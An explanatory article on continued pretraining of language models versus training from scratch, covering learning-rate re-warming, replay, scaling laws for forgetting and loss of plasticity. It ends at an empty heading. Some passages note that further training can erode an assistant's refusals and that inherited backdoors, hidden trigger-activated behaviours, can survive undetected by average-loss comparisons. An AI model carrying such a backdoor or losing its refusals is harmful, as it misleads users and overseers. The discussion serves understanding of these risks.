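# Continued pretraining and training from scratch: what a language model gains, what it inherits, and what happens to its safety

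## What is continued pretraining, and how does it differ from starting from scratch?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. A developer who trains from scratch begins with random weights and, for a large model today, needs trillions of words of text to make the model useful. Continued pretraining, which some researchers call "continual pretraining", starts with an existing model's weights and trains them in the same way on a large new body of text. Its appeal is that someone has already paid for the first run. The difficulty is that the new model starts with everything the old one learned, which can include unwanted traits as well as skills.

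### Prediction, loss and the learning rate

Language models process and generate text as tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

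Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and these losses are averaged over all positions. If the model gave the correct tokens at three positions probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, and their average is 1.03. Perfect prediction would give 0. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give 11.8, and a model with random weights starts near that value. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. In this example it is 2.8, the same as if the model were choosing evenly among 2.8 tokens.

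Differences in loss that look small can matter. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) fine-tuned two versions of a model with one billion parameters (weights) on Python code. The version previously trained only on web text reached a loss of 2.174 on unseen code, while the version already trained on some code reached 1.888. The typical probability assigned to the correct token was about 11% for the first version and about 15% for the second. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same test text, split by the same tokenizer.

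Training lowers the loss by small steps. After each batch of text the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of the step. It usually climbs for a short warm-up and then falls. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, describe the schedule behind many open models, a linear warm-up followed by a cosine-shaped decay:

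η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the number of steps since the end of the warm-up, and T is the length of the decay. In their runs η_max was 3×10⁻⁴ and η_min was a tenth of that, so the rate halfway through the decay was 1.65×10⁻⁴. Newer schedules often lower the rate only near the end of training. The pretraining runs in *ArchSpace* (2026), for example, warm up over 2,000 updates and lower the rate only in the last 20% of training, again to a tenth of the peak. With either kind of schedule, pretraining normally ends at a low learning rate. If a developer then wants the model to learn a lot more, they generally have to raise the rate again, which researchers call re-warming.

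### From random weights to an assistant

The fullest public record of this sequence is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models are first pretrained on broad text. They then go through mid-training, a planned late stage on selected data such as mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, followed by a short stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained to be a dependable assistant.

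Post-training supplies that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is updated according to their scores. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the older OLMo 2, describes how the stages differ. Each stage starts from a checkpoint from the previous stage. Mid-training keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss, supervised fine-tuning computes it only on the assistant's tokens, and the reinforcement learning stage samples 16 answers to each prompt and rewards those that pass an automatic check.

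The stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, a small model from the company Hugging Face, counting the long-document stage as part of mid-training:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad text, next-token prediction | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
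| Mid-training | Selected text, next-token prediction | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Post-training | Example answers, preferences, scored attempts | 45 billion | 37.5 billion |

Training time follows roughly the same pattern. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. The first pretraining stage took about 44 of those days, mid-training a day and a half, and post-training about nine. A developer who starts from somebody else's weights skips the 44 days of first-stage pretraining.

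Many available models are also deliberately overtrained, meaning they are trained on more tokens per parameter than is optimal for their training compute. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the optimum is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while recent production models use hundreds or thousands. Olmo 3 7B works out to about 850. Developers accept the extra training cost because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

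### Where continued pretraining fits

Continued pretraining keeps the objective of the first run, which is to predict the next token, counting every token in the loss. Fine-tuning usually uses a much smaller, more focused dataset and often changes the task as well. Raschka, in *pretraining vs finetuning vs instruction finetuning*, gives the example of a spam filter, for which the programmer replaces the model's output layer with one that has two classes, while continued pretraining on raw legal or medical text keeps the original objective. Ibrahim and colleagues confine their main claims about continued pretraining to new datasets of at least 100 billion tokens, though companies use the term for a few billion. The terms also overlap in the literature. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, use both "fine-tuning" and "continual pre-training"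 for their own procedure, in which the second dataset is about as large as the first.

Mid-training is harder to separate from continued pretraining, because the computation can be identical. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. Liu and colleagues call training "mid-training" if the data mixture keeps some general text and "continued pretraining" if it keeps none. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, make a similar distinction and warn that continued pretraining may weaken a model's general abilities. This distinction conflicts with common usage. Ibrahim and colleagues mix old data back in to avoid such losses, a technique called replay, and the result is still commonly called continual pretraining.

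*Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) finds a better distinction in common practice. Mid-training is a stage the original developer planned as part of one pipeline. Continued pretraining takes a model that was already considered finished, often another organisation's, and trains it further. The distinction also matters in practice because the original developer still has the old training data and the optimizer state, a running record of past gradients used to scale each training step. The mid-training runs in *ArchSpace* and the OLMo 2 study restored that state along with the weights. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately discarded the optimizer state at each new dataset, since people who download an open model may never receive it.

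Labels in company reports need checking against what the company did, because usage varies. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes the 200-billion-token run behind Thomson Reuters' legal model as continued pretraining, while *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it mid-training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) includes a short round of supervised fine-tuning as the last phase of "continued pretraining". Mid-training can also include data typical of post-training. The Olmo 3 team put instructions and worked reasoning into it on purpose, so a base model of this kind has already seen a fair amount of assistant-like text.

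Most companies that use continued pretraining in 2026 have knowledge that public text lacks, and they start from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Thomson Reuters extended Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, the coding company Cursor extended Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and Cisco trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on cybersecurity text. Lorica adds ByteDance, C3 AI and Reddit, which works from checkpoints that Amazon supplies. Several had tried lighter methods first. At C3 AI, looking up documents when a question was asked gave a pass rate of 11% on an internal coding test. Agents and tools raised frontier models to about 60%, but an answer then took about two minutes. The other reason to start from an existing model is money. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, head of AI research at Thomson Reuters, told Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* that a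 billion dollars spent on training from scratch "might just" yield a competitive model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, also attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American firms to cost, customization and near-frontier performance. It objects that a company can adapt and rename such a model and pass it on without disclosing its lineage, the record of which checkpoints and data it descends from. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, told the committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models.

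### Two starting points

A developer can continue pretraining from a base model or a finished assistant, and the choice matters a good deal for safety. A base model still needs post-training afterward, which largely determines what the final assistant refuses or permits. A finished assistant has already been post-trained, and training on new text may overwrite what it learned then.

The mechanism is forgetting, the loss of old performance or behaviour through training on something else. Write J_old for the loss on the old task and J_new for the loss on the new text. For one step of plain gradient descent on the new text, Liu and colleagues start from a standard inequality:

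change in J_old ≤ −η ⟨∇J_old, ∇J_new⟩ + ½ L η² ‖∇J_new‖²

The term in angle brackets measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and L is an upper limit on how sharply the old loss can curve. If the gradients point the same way and the step is small, learning the new text also improves the old task. If they point in opposing directions, the bound allows the old loss to rise, and a larger learning rate allows a larger rise. Real training uses a more elaborate optimizer, so the inequality is better at explaining why the old loss rises than at predicting by how much. Ordinary web pages or source code contain few polite refusals of dangerous requests, and the new loss does not penalize an assistant for ceasing to refuse. Researchers track the damage using the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. If it drops from 95% to 80% over a training stage, the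 refusal erosion is 15 percentage points.

Starting from a base model avoids this problem but keeps the old pretraining, including its errors and any backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A base model also isn't always available. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base version. Thomson Reuters started with an instruction-tuned Qwen 3.5, which was already a finished assistant, and then used preference training to realign it to a written constitution. The term "base model" can also be ambiguous. Cursor uses it for Kimi K2.5 to mean the model it built on, which doesn't make clear whether that model had already been through post-training.

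### Three comparisons

Whether continued pretraining worked depends on what the result is compared with. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, use 300 billion tokens of old data (the Pile, a public English collection from 2020) and 300 billion tokens of new data (SlimPajama, a cleaner collection from 2023).

Testing the new model and the original on both old and new material shows what continued pretraining added and what it erased. This comparison can't separate the effect of the new data from the effect of more training of any kind, so Liu and colleagues also train a control model on more of the original web text for the same number of tokens. Commercial reports seldom include such a control, but they usually compare the new model with the original. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report*, for example, plots its model beside the Qwen 3.5 it came from.

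Comparing a continued model with one trained from scratch on the new data alone tests whether the old weights help, since the first run could have left the network in a state from which it learns badly. Gupta and colleagues made this comparison with a 410-million-parameter model. Every continued version with a re-warmed learning rate ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than the from-scratch model. A version with a constant learning rate did worse than the from-scratch model after about 200 billion tokens. The old weights therefore helped, given a suitable schedule. But the continued models had also seen twice as much text in all, so the comparison is fair only for someone who did not have to do the first training run.

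The most demanding standard is the union baseline, a model trained from scratch on the old and new data shuffled together. It trains on the same 600 billion tokens as the continued model, so any gap between the two comes from learning the datasets in sequence. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat the baseline as an upper bound. Continued pretraining takes half as much compute if the developer already has the old model, because only the 300 billion new tokens remain. Otherwise, both routes require training on all 600 billion.

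Most companies that extend an open-weight model could not build a union baseline even if they had the money, because the original developer released the weights but not the training data. Evidence on how continued pretraining compares with that baseline therefore comes from experiments on public datasets, mostly with models far smaller than Qwen 3.5 or Kimi K2.5.

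## Can continued training match a model trained from scratch on all the data?

Continued training can come very close by the usual measures. The largest model that Ibrahim and colleagues continued training, with 10 billion parameters, ended with an average loss within 0.02 of that of a model trained from scratch on all the data. To achieve this, they raised the learning rate, lowered it again and replayed some of the old data, and each of these steps has a drawback.

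### Why resuming the old run fails

If a developer continues training a finished checkpoint on new text and changes nothing else, the learning rate stays at the low value where the first run ended. Such small updates preserve most of what the model has learned, but they also teach it little. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the rate at its final value of 3×10⁻⁵ while training an English model with 405 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of German. Of all the versions they trained, this one forgot the least English and learned the least German.

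Raising the learning rate harms a model even if the data stay the same. The team continued training a Pile model on the Pile, raising the learning rate back to its original peak of 3×10⁻⁴, and its loss on unseen Pile text rose by up to 0.1. The same schedule on SlimPajama raised the Pile loss by up to 0.35, which suggests that a little under a third of the early damage came from the learning rate and the rest from the change of data. Gupta and colleagues, who had reported the effect a year earlier, propose that large steps may push the weights out of the minimum they had settled into, and that the weights move back towards it as the rate falls. Their model had not recovered after 50 billion tokens.

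Keeping the learning rate high doesn't work either, as the model learned SlimPajama less well at a constant 3×10⁻⁴ than at a constant 3×10⁻⁵. The schedules that worked best, on both SlimPajama and German, raised the learning rate and then lowered it ("re-decaying") over the rest of the new run. Gupta and colleagues tried warm-ups lasting 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the data, and none at all. The results were about the same after 50 billion tokens, although the run without a warm-up began with a brief spike in the loss.

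The height of the new peak matters more. Both teams tried half the original peak, the original peak and double. Higher peaks made the model learn more of the new data and forget more of the old. The best choice also seems to depend on the length of the new run. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a model with a constant rate was ahead on the new data for the first 100 billion tokens, so a developer with a short run may do better not to re-warm at all. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a model month by month with new web pages and found that the best peak was 30 times lower than the original. They attributed this to their small updates of one to three billion tokens each.

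### What replay buys

Re-warming and re-decaying the learning rate let the model learn the new data but worsen forgetting, which replay addresses. Ibrahim and colleagues kept total training fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. In a 300-billion-token run with 5% replay, for example, the model sees 15 billion tokens from the Pile and 285 billion from SlimPajama.

They tested a weak change of data, from the Pile to SlimPajama, and a strong one, from the Pile to German web text. The 405-million-parameter model had a Pile loss of 2.17 before either change. Afterwards the losses were:

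| Replay share | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Union baseline | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying just 1% of old data removed more than half of the rise in Pile loss, 0.18 of 0.27 after SlimPajama and 0.73 of 1.39 after German. Further increases in replay help less, and they leave the model with a higher loss on the new data because it has seen less of it. Ibrahim and colleagues settled on 5% replay for the weaker change, to SlimPajama, and 25% for the stronger one, to German. They advise developers to try several shares in short runs first, since the differences show up early.

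With 25% replay, the continued German model and the union baseline both had an average loss of 1.75, but the continued model was 0.07 worse on the Pile and 0.09 better on German. At 50% replay, the continued model beat the baseline on both datasets, despite having seen 100 billion fewer tokens of German. This is odd because the team treats the baseline as an upper bound. They ran each experiment only once and did not remove possible duplicates between the German training and test text, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

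At 10 billion parameters, the team tested only the weak change, with 5% replay. The continued model had a loss of 1.79 on the Pile and 2.00 on SlimPajama, compared with 1.72 and 2.02 for the union baseline. On a set of standard tests, the continued model averaged 47.7% and the union baseline 48.0%.

The exception was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, where the union baseline scored 37.8% and the continued model 28.8%. Guessing would give 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their models had seen too little data, and they point to a later project by Glorioso and colleagues in which the MMLU score improved during continued pretraining. But an improved score doesn't show that the gap would close. Ibrahim and colleagues' own model also improved, from 27.3% to 28.8%, and was still nine points behind the union baseline. The gap might vanish in a longer run or with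 another random seed, but nobody has shown that for this pair of models.

### How little old data is enough

A formula for forgetting comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then trained them on 12 kinds of specialist text, including mathematics, emails and source code, with different amounts of pretraining data mixed in. From 1,500 such runs they fitted:

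L_pt = L⁰_pt + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

L_pt is the loss on pretraining data after the specialist training, and L⁰_pt is the loss before it. D is the number of distinct specialist tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining data in the new mixture. The team fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of specialist data and decreases with model size. Because of the factor (1 + B·p), replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger. The formula's predictions differed from the measured loss by about 0.5% on average.

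B is often very large. For mathematics problems it is 9,135, with α = 0.74, so mixing in 1% pretraining data divides the middle term by about 28. For English Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, B is 287 and α is 0.53, and the same 1% only halves a term that was already small. For the 1.27-billion-parameter model trained on 30 million tokens of mathematics, the formula predicts that the pretraining loss rises by about 0.20 without replay and by 0.065 with 1%. Nearly all of that 0.065 is the constant E, which replay can't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, because they trained at a higher rate than the one at which pretraining had ended, and this undid part of the benefit of the final decay. This looks like the same effect seen when a model was re-warmed on its own pretraining data.

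Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough, and their evidence is good for the setting they tested, which had at most 30 million specialist tokens. In the German experiment, with 200 billion new tokens, 1% replay left the Pile loss 0.66 above its starting value. The formula predicts more forgetting for larger datasets, because D is in the numerator, but nobody has tested it anywhere near that scale. A developer planning a run of many billions of tokens should probably start from the 5% to 25% that worked for Ibrahim and colleagues and treat 1% as a minimum.

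Replay can also help with the new task itself. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in all, of which only 4 million came from the target subject. They measured the benefit as data efficiency, where a gain of 2× means that training without replay would take twice as much target data to reach the same loss. When they trained on the target data in a separate final stage, replaying ordinary web text gave gains of 1.87× for instruction following, 1.49× for mathematics and 1.09× for code. With one continuous learning-rate schedule, as in mid-training, the gains were 2.06×, 1.85× and 1.53×.

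This seems to conflict with the table above, where more replay meant a higher loss on German. That is probably because the German data were plentiful, so each replayed token replaced one the model had never seen. Kotha and Liang had so little target data that they repeated it many times, which risks overfitting, where the model memorizes the examples without learning anything general from them. Mixing in web text slows overfitting. They also found that replay stopped helping when most of the target data had already appeared earlier in training.

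Developers who download a model seldom have its training data. In their larger tests, Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque and replayed SlimPajama in place of Meta's unreleased data. Accuracy on a Basque reasoning test rose by up to 2%. So replay doesn't require the original dataset, at least when the aim is to learn the new material. They did not measure whether substitute data protects the old abilities equally well.

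More replay is not always better, even for a developer who has all the old data. Li and colleagues tested their updated models on documentation for two programming libraries, NumPy, which dates from 1995, and PyTorch, which dates from 2016. When old web pages made up half of each update, loss fell by 0.032 on current NumPy documentation but rose by 0.034 on PyTorch documentation, because much of the old text was written before PyTorch existed. They also tried two methods that need no old data, one that penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for older months and one that penalizes changes to the model's outputs. Neither prevented forgetting nearly as well as replay.

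### Schedules that avoid re-warming

If raising the learning rate causes part of the damage, a developer could avoid lowering it so far in the first place. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an "infinite" schedule with four phases. The rate warms up once, falls to a middling value η_const, stays there for as long as data keep arriving, and drops to η_min only when the developer wants a model to release. In the last phase,

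η = η_const · (η_min / η_const)^s

where s runs from 0 to 1. If η_const is 10⁻⁴ and η_min is 3×10⁻⁵, the rate halfway through the drop is about 5.5×10⁻⁵.

The developer saves a checkpoint just before the drop. One copy goes through the last phase and becomes the released model. The other stays at η_const and continues with the next dataset, so it never needs re-warming. The developer also doesn't have to set the length of training in advance, as a cosine schedule requires. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a 405-million-parameter model on three successive portions of SlimPajama, this schedule did about as well as repeated cosine decay, with negligible forgetting. The test was easy, though, because the three portions came from the same source.

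*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) describes a harder test. The researchers trained a 570-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of English web text, then 100 billion of source code, then 100 billion of German. After the code stage, without replay, the model with repeated cosine decay averaged 38.6% on seven English tests. The infinite schedule retained more English, averaging 40.1% with η_const at 10⁻⁴ and 39.3% at 2×10⁻⁴, but at 10⁻⁴ it learned code slightly less well. With 50% replay, the averages were 46.4%, 46.4% and 46.8%, in the same order. Replay therefore raised the average by six to eight points and the infinite schedule by at most one and a half, so replay is the better choice for a developer who can do only one.

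Most developers release only the final checkpoint, after the learning rate has decayed, so people who download a model can't resume training from before the decay. Kotha and Liang ask developers to release the weights and optimizer state from before the decay as well. In their experiments, training on one continuous schedule used the target data 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficiently as the standard approach of decaying, resetting the optimizer and warming up again. Gupta and colleagues had found no benefit in starting from earlier checkpoints, but those checkpoints had not been trained on a large part of the data. A checkpoint saved just before a short final decay has been trained on nearly all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek resumed DeepSeek-V2 from before the decay and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at code and kept most of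 its ability with ordinary language.

### Predicting the settings from any checkpoint

Developers still have to choose a learning rate and a batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Trying many combinations on a large model takes a lot of compute. Researchers have formulas that give good values for training from scratch with a given amount of compute, but a continued run starts from a model that is already trained, and it isn't obvious how much the earlier training should count in those formulas.

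An answer comes from Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*. They ask how much compute a model trained from scratch on the new data would need to reach the loss that the existing checkpoint already has on it. They train small models, with 100 and 500 million parameters, on the new data and fit a curve

L(C) = L₀ + α·C^(−γ)

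where C is compute and L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Then they measure the checkpoint's loss on the new data, L_init, and solve for the equivalent compute:

C_pre = (α / (L_init − L₀))^(1/γ)

The developer adds the compute planned for the new run to get C_total = C_pre + C_cpt. The small models also show how the best learning rate falls and the best batch size grows with compute, and the developer uses these trends to find both values at C_total.

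The team tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 6 trillion tokens. For a further run of 55 billion tokens, the method selected a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 768. The model trained with these settings averaged 51.3% on a set of standard tests. A learning rate ten times higher gave 47.6%, and the other three settings they tried gave between 51.0% and 51.1%. The search used 92% less compute than trying nine settings on the full model. For a second model, with a different architecture, it used 73% less.

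The method is good at avoiding bad settings, but the evidence that it finds the best one is weaker. When Zhou and colleagues left out C_pre and treated the run as if it started from scratch, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.9 points. When they used the full compute of the original pretraining instead, it lost only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be noise.

C_pre also shouldn't be read as the value of the old weights. For this model it was 7×10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while the original pretraining took nearly 3×10²³, about 400 times as much, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. It seems unlikely that only a four-hundredth of that training was useful. A curve fitted to two small models is probably a convenient way to locate the checkpoint but a poor way to measure its value. The experiments also did not include a model trained from scratch on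 all the data, so they show how to choose settings for a continued run but not whether continuing is better.

### What continuing saves

The compute saved by continued training depends on how often the developer wants an updated model. Suppose k equal blocks of data arrive one after another, and training on one block takes one unit of compute. Retraining from scratch on all the data so far each time a block arrives takes 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k+1)/2 units in total, while continuing to train the same model on each new block takes k. For four blocks, that is 10 units compared with 4.

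Replay adds to the bill if the developer still wants to use all the new data. With a replay share ρ, each block after the first takes 1/(1−ρ) times as many training steps, a factor that Kotha and Liang also give. The total is then 1 + (k−1)/(1−ρ). The alternative is to hold the cost at k and skip some of the new data, as in the German experiment. For four blocks:

| Replay share | Cost if the model sees all new data | New data skipped if the cost stays at 4 |
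|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | none |
| 5% | 4.2 | 0.15 blocks |
| 25% | 5 | 0.75 blocks |
| 50% | 7 | 1.5 blocks |
| Retraining each time | 10 | none |

Continuing no longer uses less compute than retraining once the replay share reaches k/(k+2), which is two-thirds for four blocks and one-half for two. A developer who plans a single update with 50% replay and wants to use all the new data therefore saves no compute by continuing. The example also assumes that every unit of training is equally useful, which may not hold for a heavily overtrained base model.

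Few developers would retrain after every block, and Li and colleagues use a more realistic comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages from May 2013, then updated it with each of the next 113 monthly collections, up to July 2024. Half of each update was replay, and the peak learning rate fell from month to month. They compared this model with a series of seven models, a new one trained from scratch about every two years. The continued model used 440 billion tokens, and the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion in total, 2.6 times as many. The continued model had almost the same loss as the retrained models on older web pages and did better on current ones, partly because it was updated every month.

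However, the continued model needed more training to get there. It trained on 440 billion tokens in total, while the last retrained model trained on 220 billion. Training on everything at once still worked better for the same number of tokens. When Li and colleagues limited the continued model to 220 billion, its loss was higher than that of the retrained models by 0.028 on older pages and 0.018 on current ones. Continuing used less compute overall because it avoided training on the same data seven times. On a set of 22 general tests, the last retrained model scored 50.6%, the continued model 49.3%, and the best continued model of any kind 50.1%.

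### What the models have been shown to match on

In this research, two models "match" if they have similar average loss on unseen text and similar average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. Ibrahim and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared only base models, which had no trained refusals that continued training could weaken. The closest either study came to a safety test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On its two versions, the continued 10-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% and 35.0%, and the one trained from scratch on all the data scored 23.1% and 36.2%.

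Equal average loss is very weak evidence that two models share the same rare behaviours. Suppose two models differ only on one token in 100,000, where their losses differ by 10 because one gives the correct token a probability about 22,000 times higher. Their average losses would differ by 0.0001. Ibrahim and colleagues report losses to two decimal places, so a backdoor, or a habit of answering one kind of dangerous request, could be present in one model and absent from the other without changing any number in their tables.

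Kotha and Liang trained one finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to operate websites. Its accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and replaying ordinary instructions and answers raised it by up to 4.5%. They did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests, or whether replaying safety data would have helped it do so.

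## When is starting from scratch the better choice?

A long first run may leave a network harder to train further, in which case reusing the old weights saves money at the start but limits the model later. The evidence for this comes mostly from small models, and it is weaker for continued pretraining than for some other ways of reusing weights. Ibrahim and colleagues came within 0.02 of the union baseline by continuing to train a 10-billion-parameter model, but that model had seen only 30 tokens per parameter in its first run, while Olmo 3 7B has seen about 850.

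### Warm starts and loss of plasticity

The worry that earlier training can hurt a model grew out of work on image classifiers. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then on all of it. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on all of the data from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started networks did worse on new images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an 18-layer network scored 74.4% after a warm start and 78.0% from scratch. With 100 classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. Warm-starting barely reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a much simpler model whose loss has no separate local minima where training can get stuck.

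Changing the learning rate and batch size didn't make warm-starting worthwhile. Some warm-started networks did catch up, but they took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so they had more or less forgotten the first round of training. Ash and Adams also found that new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already fitted, so the two halves of the data affected the weights unequally. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every old weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. This makes the network less confident, so the old images produce larger gradients again. With λ = 0.6, the networks matched the accuracy of fresh ones and trained much faster.

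These results don't carry over directly to language models. The image networks trained on the same pictures hundreds of times, until they had nothing left to learn from them, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text once or a few times and never predicts it perfectly. In the language-model experiments of *FIRE* (2026), resetting all the weights worked less well than keeping them, even when the old model had trained well past its best checkpoint. Another finding by Ash and Adams may carry over. When they moved a network from one image dataset to another, the old weights often helped if the second dataset was small and hurt if it was large.

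Researchers call the broader problem loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of what the network learned before. Reports of lost plasticity go back to 2000, but most came from small networks, and few involved natural language. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

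The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model kept improving until the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it turned. The team fitted the turning point as

T = 1.3×10⁻⁵ · P^0.827

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table of token embeddings, and T counts blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts it at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. SmolLM3, with three billion, would have reached it at about 4.5 trillion, and its developers trained it on 11 trillion.

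At the turning point, a model has only stopped getting better at learning Vietnamese, and the decline was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier state, so they did not show that a fresh network would have learned Vietnamese better. They also found the decline in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of data can't be the whole cause. They measured several internal changes, such as growing weights and inactive units, but none tracked the decline in every model.

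### A scaling law for reused models

The most systematic comparison is by Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. They carried out more than 450 training runs with base models of 15 million to one billion parameters, all pretrained on web text. Some then went through continued pretraining on code or mathematics. Others went through model growth, in which the developer enlarges the network and trains it further, here on the same web text. In the version called stacking, the larger model consists of the old layers and a copy of them on top. Continued pretraining changes the data and keeps the model's size, while growth in these experiments did the reverse. In both cases the final loss followed

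L(D₁, D₂) = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the loss on unseen text from the second stage, and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of training tokens in the first and second stages. E is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and A sets the scale of the rest. The exponent α₁ describes how much the first stage lowers the loss, α₂ how quickly the second stage would lower it further, and α₃ how much a longer first stage slows that improvement. All of them are positive, and the logarithm is natural.

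A longer first stage makes D₁^(−α₁) smaller, so the second stage starts from a lower loss, but it also shrinks the effective exponent on D₂, α₂ − α₃ log D₁, so the loss then falls more slowly. For stacking, the fitted exponent drops from 0.050 after 10 billion first-stage tokens to 0.036 after a trillion. Each doubling of D₂ then removes 2.5% of the reducible loss from data, instead of 3.4%. For continued pretraining on code, the exponent drops only from 0.103 to 0.098, and the reduction per doubling from 6.9% to 6.6%.

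Liew and Kato tested this formula against several others on a model with 100 million parameters. The table gives the typical error of each in predicting the loss, in thousandths:

| Formula | Code | Code with 25% replay | Mathematics | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Same formula with α₃ = 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| (A·D₁^(−α₁) + F)·D₂^(−α₂) + E | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
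| A·D₁^(−α₁) + F·D₂^(−α₂) + E | 3.9 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| A·(D₁ + D₂)^(−α) + E | 21.3 | not tested | 23.5 | 25 |

The full formula fits best in every case, but its α₃ term improves the prediction by only 0.0005 for code, compared with cutting the error by almost two-thirds for stacking. The term also helped when continued pretraining began from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed, so re-warming can't explain all of the slowdown.

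The last formula treats both stages as one continuous run in which every token counts equally, and it fits badly. This is another reason to use Zhou and colleagues' single training curve only for choosing settings.

### When does scratch overtake reuse?

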